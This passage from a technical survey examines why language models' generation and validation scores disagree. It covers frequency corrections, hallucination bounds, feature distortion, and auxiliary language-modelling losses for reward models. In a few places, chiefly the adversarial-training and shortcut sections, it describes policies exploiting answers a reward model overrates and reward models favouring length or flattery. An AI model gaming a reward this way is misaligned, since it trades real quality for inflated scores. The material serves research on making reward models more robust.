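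Long answers make the problem worse, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Rodriguez and colleagues give an example from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with checkable requirements. The task is to rewrite a sentence as an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google model with nine billion parameters, gave a higher probability to a short email with too few placeholders than to one that met the requirement. Across all candidate emails for this prompt, the correlation between the log of the generator's probability and the validator log-odds was −24, and the generator's AUROC was 43.1%, worse than guessing.

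### The probabilities of a consistent agent

To find a better rule, Rodriguez and colleagues imagine a rational agent that answers a question while unsure which answers are correct. Let v be a list that labels every possible answer as valid (1) or invalid (0). For the noble gases, the true list has a 1 for every accepted spelling of the seven gases' names and a 0 for everything else. The agent doesn't know the true list, so it gives each possible list a probability p(v).

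The validator's probability for an answer y is the total probability of the lists on which y is valid:

p_V(y) = Σ p(v), summed over lists with v_y = 1.

For the generator, the agent also needs a habit of speech, π(y | v), which is how often it would give answer y if it knew that v was the true list. The habit can favor common answers over rare ones, but it never selects an answer that v labels invalid. Rodriguez and colleagues base this restriction on a maxim of the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should not say what they believe to be false. The generator is then a mixture of these habits, weighted by how much the agent believes each list:

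p_G(y) = Σ p(v) · π(y | v), summed over lists with v_y = 1.

The next step is to ask the same agent for a wrong answer. It now uses another habit, π′(y | v), which never selects an answer that v labels valid, so

p_G′(y) = Σ p(v) · π′(y | v), summed over lists with v_y = 0.

Dividing p_G(y) by p_V(y) gives the average of π(y | v) over the lists on which y is valid. This is how readily the agent says y when it considers y right. Dividing p_G′(y) by 1 − p_V(y) gives the average of π′(y | v) over the other lists, or how readily the agent offers y as a wrong answer when it considers y wrong. If r is the second average divided by the first, rearranging gives the theorem:

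p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) · r.

For any answer with p_V strictly between 0 and 1, the validator log-odds equal log p_G − log p_G′ + log r.

A hypothetical example shows how the frequency of an answer cancels out. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that an answer is valid. It gives that answer 10% of the time when it is asked for a valid answer and believes this one is valid, and also 10% of the time when it is asked for an invalid answer and believes this one is invalid. Then p_G is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, p_G′ is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and their ratio is 4, the same as the validator's odds of 0.8 to 0.2. If the answer were a rare term that the agent used only 1% of the time in both cases, the probabilities would fall to 0.008 and 0.002, but their ratio would still be 4.

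The definitions also imply that p_G(y) can't exceed p_V(y), whatever the value of r, because π can't exceed 1. An agent that generates an answer 60% of the time must consider it at least 60% likely to be valid. Rare phrasing can explain why a model seldom generates an answer it judges valid, but not why p_G(y) would exceed p_V(y).

An agent can still reject its own answers without breaking this rule. Suppose it has no information about someone's birthday but has to name a date. It gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, and as a validator it also gives each date a 1/365 chance of being right. If asked whether the date it named is correct, it will answer "no", even though the two sets of probabilities match. Some of the contradictions in yes-or-no tests may arise this way, because a model had to guess and then correctly judged that its guess was probably wrong.

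### The term that can't be measured

Rodriguez and colleagues set r to 1, which makes log r zero. They assume that a common phrase is common whether the speaker wants a right answer or a wrong one, so the two averages in r are about equal. They acknowledge that they can't check this directly, and they consider r intractable to estimate even for simple questions. Calculating r for helium would require knowing how often the model would offer helium as a wrong answer in cases where it believed helium was not a noble gas. Nobody can pick out those cases, and a real language model may not have a coherent set of beliefs.

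The ratio r can be very far from 1, as in the guessed birthday example. If the agent believes a date is right, it always names that date. If it believes the date is wrong, it offers that date as a wrong answer with probability 1/364, because there are 364 wrong dates to choose from. So r is 1/364, and setting it to 1 would turn odds of 1 to 364 into even odds.

Because r is the same for all 365 dates, this error shifts every score by the same amount, which changes neither the order of the answers nor the correlation. Rodriguez and colleagues calculate their measures separately for each prompt and then average them, so r only has to be similar for different answers to the same question. Even this may not hold, because a model asked for a wrong answer may prefer a tempting mistake to an absurd one. That would raise r for tempting mistakes and push their corrected scores below what the verdicts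 justify.

### An example with noble gases

The following invented probabilities describe a model that has to name a noble gas, first correctly and then incorrectly. Oganesson is a noble gas that few people mention, and hydrogen is a familiar gas that isn't noble.

| Answer | Probability when asked for a right answer | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
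| Helium | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 | 3.4 |
| Oganesson | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 30 | 3.4 |
| Hydrogen | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1 | −2.3 |

By the raw probabilities in the first column, hydrogen looks like a better answer than oganesson, because the model names it 67 times as often. The log-ratios score the two noble gases equally, and well above hydrogen, even though the model names helium 2,000 times as often as oganesson. If r is 1, a consistent validator would give each noble gas a 97% chance of being valid and hydrogen a 9% chance. Ranking answers by log-ratio instead of raw probability would raise the generator's AUROC from 50% to 100%, since the raw probabilities rank only one of the two correct answers above the incorrect one.

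### Correcting the scores of untrained models

The correction needs no training, so Rodriguez and colleagues first applied it to existing models, in two versions. The first follows the theorem and subtracts the log-probability of the answer after a prompt that asks for an incorrect answer. However, developers rarely train models to give wrong answers on request, so this probability may be a poor estimate of p_G′. The second subtracts the answer's unconditional log-probability, which the model assigns to the text with no question before it. The theorem doesn't directly support this substitute, but it takes less compute and also penalizes common or generic text.

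The researchers tested Gemma-2-9b-it on IFEval and on a task that asks for examples of categories such as furniture. They tested the larger Gemma-4-31b-it on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

| Score | IFEval AUROC | IFEval correlation | HumanEval AUROC | HumanEval correlation | Category AUROC | Category correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability | 57.5 | 16.3 | 65.7 | 34.1 | 66.9 | 31.5 |
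| Minus unconditional log-probability | 81.0 | 44.0 | 72.9 | 22.4 | 77.7 | 50.0 |
| Minus log-probability as a wrong answer | 64.5 | 25.3 | 71.1 | 38.5 | 81.2 | 48.0 |

Subtracting the unconditional log-probability helped most on IFEval, where it raised the generator's AUROC from 57.5% to 81.0% and the correlation from 16.3 to 44.0. For the prompt about the email with placeholders, the AUROC rose from 43.1% to 85.3% and the correlation from −24 to 64.

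In Rodriguez and colleagues' results on HumanEval, subtracting the unconditional log-probability raised the AUROC but lowered the correlation from 34.1 to 22.4, a drop several times the standard errors of 2.2 and 3.0. This contradicts their statement that both corrections improve both measures on every task. The two measures can move in opposite directions because the correlation, unlike the AUROC, also depends on how the scores vary among the correct programs and among the incorrect ones.

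The choice of candidates probably helped the corrections on HumanEval. The researchers made all the correct programs unlikely by changing their variable names to capital letters. That change has nothing to do with a program's quality, so a frequency correction should fix its effect on probability. Neither version of the correction was consistently best, and the theory doesn't predict which will work better on a given task.

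### How much of the gap is real

When the gap is a difference in ability between generator and validator, the correction can remove it almost completely. In the paper's main comparison, on held-out prompts, the untrained Gemma-2-9b-it had an AUROC of 78.2% as a corrected generator and 78.4% as a validator on IFEval. The validator's apparent advantage on this task came from using raw probabilities as the generator's score. A clear difference remained on the other two tasks, where the corrected generator scored 72.9% and the validator 90.8% on HumanEval, and 81.2% and 94.9% on category examples.

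The correction removes less of the inconsistency. On those IFEval prompts, the two roles were equally good at separating right replies from wrong ones, but they often scored individual replies differently, and the correlation was only 35.5. Even at the higher figure of 44.0, the two scores share only about 19% of their variation, compared with 3% before the correction. The share rises from 10% to 25% on category examples, and from 12% to 15% at best on HumanEval. Frequency therefore accounts for a noticeable part of the disagreement, but most of it remains. Some of the remainder may not be inconsistency, because variation in r and poor estimates of p_G′ would also lower the correlation.

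Questions with a single correct answer provide a cleaner test because the agent's habit of speech can't lead it to another valid answer. This means p_G must equal p_V, however rare the answer is. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied such questions using 150 invented facts, like the name of a cure for a made-up disease. They trained eight open models from four families on ten paraphrases of each fact, then asked the models to supply the answer, to confirm it, and to reject a false one.

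In all four families, the models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. At some stages, verification was well above chance while generation was close to zero. The gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted throughout in Phi-4 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed and verification declined more slowly. The frequency of different correct answers can't explain these results, because each question had only one right answer, and a consistent agent that recognized it would also give it.

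Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on updated facts with new answers. The models began to generate the new answers and almost stopped generating the old ones, but as validators they accepted both. These verdicts contradict each other if a question has only one answer, but some of the invented facts may allow two. For example, one training sentence calls a substance "a cure" for a disease, and a second cure doesn't make the first one false.

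Similar gaps appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when the researchers asked about stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither give nor verify answers about the least documented events. They could verify but not give answers about better documented events, and could do both for the best documented ones. The researchers couldn't control the models' training data, so they used the amount of public coverage as a rough guide to what it contained.

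### A lower bound on generation errors

There is also a mathematical reason to expect more errors in generating than in judging. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of misclassifying answers as valid or invalid, under certain conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, state the theorem with these assumptions:

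- The set of plausible texts is finite and consists of valid texts V and errors E, with at least one text in each.
- The training distribution p contains no errors.
- The model p̂ can be any probability distribution over the plausible texts. Its generation error, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E.
- The classification test draws half of its texts from p and half uniformly at random from E. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Its rate of wrong decisions is err_iiv ("is it valid").

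The theorem is then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted texts.

In the proof, 2 · err_iiv equals the training probability of the rejected valid texts plus the fraction of errors that the classifier accepts, because the test is half valid texts and half errors. Each accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|, so this fraction is no larger than the total probability the model gives to accepted errors. The training probability of the rejected valid texts exceeds the model's probability for all rejected texts by at most δ. Rejected texts include both errors and valid texts, and the valid texts contribute at most |V|/|E| to the model's probability, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The model's probabilities for accepted and rejected errors add up to err.

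In the guessed birthday example, one date is valid, 364 are errors, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about all the errors and wrong about the valid date, so err_iiv is one half. It accepts no dates, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

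The result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2023 paper by Kalai and Vempala, to a wider range of errors. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, it implies that if 20% of them appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong. This fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that models need more exposure to a fact to generate it than to verify it, although the theorem doesn't cover prompting a model to verify a fact.

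The bound is useful only when |V|/|E| and δ are small. For a question with one right and one wrong answer, |V|/|E| is 1, so the bound is never above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions that doesn't need δ. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model that gave the accepted texts too much or too little probability could lower its loss by rescaling that probability. Later training can make δ large, and then the theorem no longer guarantees a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues note that a model trained to avoid false statements should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

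The classifier in the theorem is also very different from a validator, because it applies a cutoff to the raw probability of generating an answer and never uses the model's judgment of whether the answer is correct. With the invented noble-gas figures and the 111 other elements as errors, the cutoff would be 0.009, so the classifier would accept hydrogen and reject oganesson. The mistake about oganesson would hardly affect err_iiv, because valid answers appear in the test as often as in the training data, where oganesson is rare. The errors in the test are also random, whereas a model mostly writes errors to which it assigns a high probability. A model could therefore have a low err_iiv and still fail to detect its own mistakes.

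## Theory: why a second objective might make a reward model more accurate

A language-modelling loss on the preferred answers adds no information about which answers people prefer, and it can affect the scores only through the hidden states. Researchers have still suggested that it might make the scores more accurate by counteracting problems with preference training. That training may damage what the backbone learned in pretraining, leave the reward model open to exploitation, or reward features that have little to do with quality.

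### Damage to pretrained features

A new reward head usually starts with random weights, while the backbone is already pretrained. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed how training both at once can do harm. They compared fine-tuning, which updates the whole network, with linear probing, which freezes the backbone and trains only the head.

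The theory covers a simple network with the output v · (Bx), where the matrix B turns an input x into features and v is the head. Under a squared-error loss, the update to B is a product of the head's weights, the prediction errors and the training inputs. Training therefore changes B only along directions that occur in the training inputs. The head adapts to the changed features, but an input with no component along those directions keeps its old features, which the head no longer fits.

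A small example, based on a drawing in the paper, shows the size of the effect. Each input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. This feature is already perfect, so the head v only has to reach 1. In every training example x₂ is zero, so training can change v and b₁ but not b₂, and it stops once v · b₁ = 1. The table shows the values at the end of training with very small steps. The correct output in each of the last two columns is 1.

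| What is trained | Final v | Final b₁ | Output for familiar input (1, 0) | Output for unfamiliar input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything, head starts at 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Everything, head starts at 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 |
| Head first, then everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

It is tempting to blame large, random updates from an untrained head. But a head that starts at zero sends no update at all into the features at first, and the damage still happens. What matters is how far the head starts from a good one. Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error outside the training directions, and this bound increases with the head's initial misalignment,

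φ² = |(v₀ · v\*)² − (v\* · v\*)²|,

where v₀ is the initial head and v\* the ideal one. The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping early doesn't avoid the problem. It also gets weaker as the pretrained features get worse, and if they are bad enough it no longer guarantees any error.

The researchers then tested real image classifiers on ten datasets that differed from the training data. Fine-tuning was more accurate on average than linear probing on familiar images (85.1% versus 82.9%) but less accurate on unfamiliar ones (59.3% versus 66.2%). It beat linear probing on only two of the ten unfamiliar datasets, both of which closely imitate the training data. Training the head first and then the whole network gave the best averages on both familiar and unfamiliar images, 85.7% and 68.9%. On one dataset, this order changed the features about one-twentieth as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

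Yang and colleagues looked for the same effect in reward models. After training on 8,000 preference pairs, a model with a frozen backbone ranked 68.8% of pairs correctly on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while a fully trained model ranked 65.1% correctly. On their other unfamiliar test, human judgements from MT-Bench, the two were nearly level at 67.6% and 67.7%. With 40,000 pairs the fully trained model was ahead on both tests, and with 400,000 it led by seven points on HHH-Alignment, so with more data the benefit of adapting the features outweighs any damage. The evidence for harmful distortion in reward models therefore comes from one test set and a small amount of training data.

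A language-modelling loss could limit the damage because its output layer is pretrained and already fits the hidden states, so an update that distorts them will usually make text prediction worse. We can extend the two-dimensional example with a second output that starts out correct and has its own loss on the same training inputs. If the weight of this second output is fixed, b₁ returns to 1 and the unfamiliar input gets the right score, even though neither loss includes any unfamiliar data. If the weight can change, it adapts to the distorted feature too, and the output for the unfamiliar input improves only from 0.79 to 0.84. A real next-token layer has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, which should constrain the features more than a single output can. But it doesn't start out predicting the preferred answers perfectly, so its loss also changes the features.

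Training the head first would be a remedy that needs less compute and no second loss. Yang and colleagues didn't compare against it, so their experiments can't show that predicting text is the better way to prevent distortion.

### Training against an adversary

Yang and colleagues derived their auxiliary losses from a different idea. In reinforcement learning, the language model (the policy) will exploit any answers that the reward model overrates. The researchers therefore consider a reward model that has to do well against the policy that exploits it most:

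minimise L_pref + γ · max_π J(r, π), with

J(r, π) = (average score of the answers that π writes) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here γ sets the importance of the adversary, and π_ref is the original language model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers y that the policy generates, and it is zero if the two models are identical. Without this KL penalty, the policy could put all its probability on whatever string of tokens scores highest, however unnatural. Developers often use the same penalty in actual reinforcement learning.

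The best policy for this adversary has a known formula:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible answers, equally likely under the original model, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4. If β is 1, the best policy writes the higher-scoring answer 69% of the time, and if β is 0.1, 99.97% of the time.

Solving the formula for the score gives

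r(x, y) = β · log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Since Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting this expression into the preference loss yields

L_DPO = −log σ( β · log(π\*(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β · log(π\*(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)) ),

where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. This is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

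The adversary's term also simplifies. At the best policy, J equals the average of β · log Z(x). By the formula above, β · log Z(x) equals r(x, y) − β · log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) for any answer y. Yang and colleagues use the chosen answers, y_c, and assume that their scores average zero. This assumption is harmless because adding a constant to every score changes neither the preference loss nor π\*. J then equals the average of −β · log π\*(y_c|x) over the data, plus a constant. Minimising this average makes the chosen answers more probable under π\*, so it is a language-modelling loss, L_LM.

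The researchers then split the preference loss into two parts with weights 1 − α and α, and rewrite the second part as a DPO loss. The full objective becomes

(1 − α) · L_pref + α · L_DPO(π\*) + γβ · L_LM(π\*).

At this stage the DPO term is the preference loss written in different notation, so it adds nothing new. Only the language-modelling term comes from the adversary, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why it helped more in their experiments.

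So far π\* has been defined entirely by the score, so the only way to lower the language-modelling term is to raise the scores of chosen answers relative to those of everything else the original model might write. Yang and colleagues then "relax" this relationship and replace π\* with the network's own next-token layer. This step is weak because the layer shares only the hidden states with the reward head, so it can learn to predict the chosen answers while every score stays the same. The derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that training this layer will affect the scores.

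They also considered keeping the tie, which would give the loss

L_pref − γ · r(x, y_c) + γβ · log Z(x).

But Z(x) is a sum over every answer the original model could write, and they judged it too inefficient to compute. The derivation therefore motivates the two-headed design but doesn't prove that the design resists an adversary. Two earlier papers they cite used the same adversarial objective to improve DPO, which doesn't need this substitution because the language model's probabilities are the score.

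The resulting method, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), minimises (1 − α) · L_pref + α · L_reg, where π now stands for the next-token layer's probabilities. L_reg has three versions:

| Version | L_reg |
|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ( β · log(π(y_c\|x) / π_ref(y_c\|x)) − β · log(π(y_r\|x) / π_ref(y_r\|x)) ) |
| DPO without the original model | −log σ( β · log(π(y_c\|x) / π(y_r\|x)) ) |
| Language modelling | −log σ( β · log π(y_c\|x) ) |

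The language-modelling version, which is the default, differs slightly from the usual loss, −log π(y_c|x). For a long answer it is almost exactly β times that loss. It matters even at the small default settings, α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, because the loss adds up over tokens. An answer of 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 has an L_reg of about 20 and contributes 0.2 to the total, while a pair with tied scores contributes 0.69 through the preference loss.

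### Shortcuts in the preference data

A reward model can also easily lower the preference loss by relying on the wrong features. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, divide the features of an answer into those that reflect the qualities people want and "spurious" ones such as length, tone and flattery. A reward model that relies on spurious features loses accuracy on data where they no longer correlate with the labels.

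For example, suppose the longer answer is the preferred one in 70% of the training pairs. A reward model that uses only length can reach 70% accuracy and lower its loss from 0.69, the loss from random guessing, to 0.61. On new data where people prefer the longer answer only 40% of the time, the same model is right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Length is the best-documented shortcut. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that learned reward models' scores correlated very strongly with length, at the expense of other features. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that in mathematics, where checking an answer takes symbolic work, a reward model tends to rely on how detailed the solution is.

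The evidence that reward heads favor common tokens is weaker. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Common tokens such as "The" and "A" were overrepresented when the researchers ranked tokens by the generation probabilities of fine-tuned language models. Because this finding is about generators, it doesn't show that a reward head favors common tokens.

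A language-modelling loss might help because a model can't predict text from its length alone, so its hidden states have to keep information about grammar, subject and facts that the reward head can use. However, the reward head may not use it. The pretrained backbone already contains rich features, and reward models built on it still learn to prefer long answers. The loss doesn't remove the length shortcut either, because tracking an answer's length helps the model predict where it ends. This argument therefore depends on the previous one about distortion. A language-modelling loss can help here only if preference training would otherwise erase the better features or make the shortcuts so prominent that the head relies on them.

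Other methods target shortcuts directly. Ye and colleagues penalize the squared correlation between the scores and each shortcut on a list, and report higher accuracy on several kinds of unfamiliar data. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites chosen answers without changing their meaning and gives a pair less weight if the rewriting shifts its score margin or reverses the preference. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trains a reward model on selected ties to reduce its reliance on spurious features. These methods need a list of shortcuts, a way to rewrite answers or extra data. A language-modelling loss needs none of these, but it doesn't identify which features are spurious. If it does reduce the use of shortcuts, it should help most on pairs where the better answer is shorter or plainer.

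### Scores from the model's own probabilities

A network trained with an auxiliary DPO loss can score a response with its reward head or with the scaled log-ratio in the DPO loss, β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which Razin and colleagues call an implicit reward. Their Hamiltonian-cycle model without a reward head used the implicit reward. Earlier studies had found that implicit rewards often rank unseen pairs less accurately than a reward head. To find out why, Razin and colleagues compared the two using the same starting models, preference data and loss.

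They first worked out how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other answer, assuming that the hidden states stay fixed. For a reward head, the change is

η · g · ⟨h_other, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩,

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability the model gives to the wrong choice. The other answer gains if its hidden state is more similar to that of the chosen answer than to that of the rejected one. Its wording matters only through its hidden state. Because hidden states largely encode meaning, a paraphrase of the chosen answer should gain as well.

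For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each answer. Each similarity between hidden states is multiplied by a coefficient

ρ = m − p − q + s.

Here m is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, p and q are the probabilities the model gives each token at the other's position, and s is the overlap between its next-token predictions at the two positions. Suppose the model divides its probability equally between "yes" and "sure" at both positions. Then p, q and s are all 0.5, so ρ is 0.5 for identical tokens and −0.5 for different ones. If the chosen answer contains "yes", training raises the score of "yes" and lowers that of "sure". The two mean the same, but they have to share the available probability, as the correct names of noble gases do.

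Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for answers of one token. If neither token in a test pair occurred as an answer in training, the implicit reward gives both the same score throughout training, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. A reward head can still rank such pairs correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

A controlled experiment produced an even larger failure. The researchers trained four small models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen answers expressed agreement, with sentences such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected answers expressed disagreement. The reward heads and the implicit rewards both ranked every original pair correctly. When the researchers tested rewordings such as "My response would be certainly", the reward heads still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked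 only about 2% of pairs correctly.

Memorizing words is unusually easy in this task because it has only four chosen and four rejected sentences. The researchers also trained six models of one to eight billion parameters on ordinary data, using either 2,000 chat pairs or 1,000 mathematics pairs. They also trained the model to output "Yes" for chosen answers and "No" for rejected ones, then included the probability of "Yes" as a validator's score.

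| Training data | Test data | Reward head | Probability of "Yes" | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
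| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

The mathematics results fit the theory well. The three scores were equally good on familiar problems, but on the other mathematics set the implicit reward was hardly better than guessing. The chat results are less clear. The implicit reward was 10.6 points behind on ordinary chat and only 6.3 points behind on the paraphrased and translated answers, although the theory suggests that new wording should hurt it more. Razin and colleagues attribute its poor result on ordinary chat to those test answers also differing in wording from the training answers. That is plausible, but it means we can't tell from the chat data whether the implicit reward is sensitive to wording or weaker more generally.

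After chat training, however, the implicit reward beat the reward head by almost ten points on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Feature distortion may explain the result, since an implicit reward uses the pretrained next-token layer and needs no new head. But the probability of "Yes" comes from the same layer and did no better than the reward head, which counts against this explanation.

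The "Yes" column is perhaps the most informative for generator-validator consistency. A validator's score uses next-token probabilities, as an implicit reward does, but it generalized more like a reward head. The important difference is that an implicit reward comes from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, while the other two scores come from the hidden state after the network has processed the answer.

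### Whether generating is the obstacle

Implicit rewards may also be weak because they require the model to learn a harder task. Raising an answer's implicit reward makes the model more likely to generate that answer, so the model seems to have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. This should lower its accuracy on tasks where writing a good answer is harder than checking one.

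The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment tested this idea. The implicit reward model never generated a valid route, but it ranked the test pairs slightly better than a reward head trained on the same 1,000 graphs, which ranked 98.0% of them correctly. A short proof shows that scoring well doesn't require generating well. If we multiply the original probability of every valid answer by e^(δ/β) and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1, the implicit reward of every valid answer is exactly δ higher than that of every invalid one. But if the original model almost never generated a valid answer, the new one may still almost never do so.

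This refutes the claim that an implicit reward must learn to generate before it can verify. The theorem shows only that a suitable set of probabilities exists, not that training will find it as easily in every task. The experiment covers one artificial task with graphs of ten points. Razin and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The difference remained when the reward head used the average of all the answer's hidden states instead of the last one, and when the implicit reward left out π_ref.

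*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a related weakness in implicit rewards for individual tokens. According to theoretical work it cites, these rewards fit the training data but often generalize poorly. The paper attributes this to the noise from dividing one final outcome among many tokens.

Sharing hidden states with a generator is therefore different from using the generator's probabilities as the score. GRM shares hidden states. Even when its second objective is a DPO loss, it still takes its score from the reward head, so the weaknesses of implicit rewards don't apply to it. The analysis by Razin and colleagues also gives a reason to protect the hidden states, because a reward head can rank new wordings correctly only if those states still encode meaning. But sharing hidden states doesn't guarantee that the reward head and the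 next-token layer agree.

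## Experiments that add a language-modelling loss

The most direct test of what a language-modelling loss contributes is an ablation, which compares two reward models that are identical except that one is trained without the loss. In practice the two models often differ in other ways, such as the amount of text they are trained on or the shape of the reward head. The earliest ablations date from 2021 and used models long out of date, but their designs are still informative.

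### A verifier that also predicts solutions

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K and tested a joint objective on it. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 training problems with human-written solutions. They used this generator to sample 100 solutions to each problem and labeled a solution correct if its final answer was right. They then initialized a verifier from the generator's weights and trained it for one pass over the roughly 750,000 labeled solutions. They tested the verifier by best-of-n sampling, with 100 solutions per test problem, and measured the share of problems solved.

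Cobbe and colleagues computed the verifier's score from the next-token layer instead of adding a separate reward head. They reserved one token in the vocabulary and scaled and shifted its logit with two trained parameters. The logits for the other tokens were still used to predict text. The correctness loss was the squared difference between score and label, and the cross-entropy loss described earlier gave almost the same results.

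For the joint objective, Cobbe and colleagues trained the verifier on half labeled solutions and half human-written ones, which it learned to predict token by token. They repeated the human-written solutions about 100 times to make the halves equal, and added the two losses without weights. The joint verifier performed better throughout than one trained only on the labels, and they call adding the language-modelling loss "a strict improvement", though they plotted the comparison without giving exact figures. Their explanation is that learning how solutions are written should help the verifier tell them apart.

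The joint verifier also saw twice as much data in each pass, and the extra half consisted entirely of correct, human-written solutions. The generator it started from had already trained on these solutions, but the verifier without the second loss didn't see them again. A stricter control would have given that verifier the same solutions with the label "correct".

Cobbe and colleagues also compared their default verifier, which predicted after every token whether the solution would turn out right, with one that predicted only after the last token. Predicting after every token is harder, and the default verifier learned more slowly at first. But it ended up better and was still improving late in training, when the single-prediction verifier had begun to overfit. The researchers suggest that the extra predictions made the verifier judge the reasoning along the way instead of memorizing final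 answers.

An experiment with dropout also supports this explanation. Dropout is a standard defence against overfitting that switches off random parts of a network during training. With 20% dropout, the single-prediction verifier did about as well as the one that scored every token. Scoring every token therefore seems to help mostly by protecting against overfitting, which a general-purpose method can also do. The language-modelling loss might work in the same way. Cobbe and colleagues tested it without dropout, so we can't tell from their results whether it still helps when the verifier has another defence.

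### Text prediction in an earlier stage of training

Askell and colleagues added the language-modelling loss at a different point. They had few human comparisons for the tasks they cared about, so they first trained on millions of pairs from public websites, such as Stack Exchange answers with more and fewer votes, and then fine-tuned on the smaller datasets. They call the first stage preference model pre-training. Its loss was

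L = λ · L_pref + μ · L_LM,

where L_LM is the loss for predicting the whole text of the better sample, including the prompt. They compared four versions of this stage, mainly by pretraining on Reddit comments and then fine-tuning on two tasks: choosing the better summary, and choosing the right ending for a passage.

| Loss in the first stage | λ | μ | Accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with skipping the stage |
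|---|---|---|---|
| None (stage skipped) | – | – | – |
| Preference only | 1 | 0 | Higher with few fine-tuning pairs, lower with many |
| Text prediction only | 0 | 1 | About the same |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Consistently higher |

Text prediction alone can't explain the improvement, because models trained only to predict text used the same preferred samples and gained almost nothing. This is unsurprising, since they had already trained on 400 billion tokens of text. The improvement also isn't the sum of the two separate effects. With many fine-tuning pairs, preference training alone had a negative effect and text prediction alone had almost none, yet the combination had a positive effect. The language-modelling loss must therefore have changed what the network learned from the preference pairs. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the network learns trivial features from preference training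 alone, although they didn't examine the features directly.

The experiment can't show what happens when developers leave out the language-modelling loss altogether. To keep everything else equal, Askell and colleagues fine-tuned all four versions with both losses, each with a weight of one, so even the model that skipped the first stage was later trained to predict text. This design may also have put the preference-only version at a disadvantage. Its hidden states had become less suited to text prediction in the first stage, so during fine-tuning the model had to relearn text prediction while learning the new task.

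### GRM's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

Yang and colleagues tested the language-modelling loss in a single stage of training, which is how most developers would use it. They used Gemma-2B as the base model and trained reward models on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection. They measured accuracy on 8,000 held-out pairs from the same collection and on two datasets from other sources, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. Except for one version with a frozen backbone, they trained every model for two passes over the data using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

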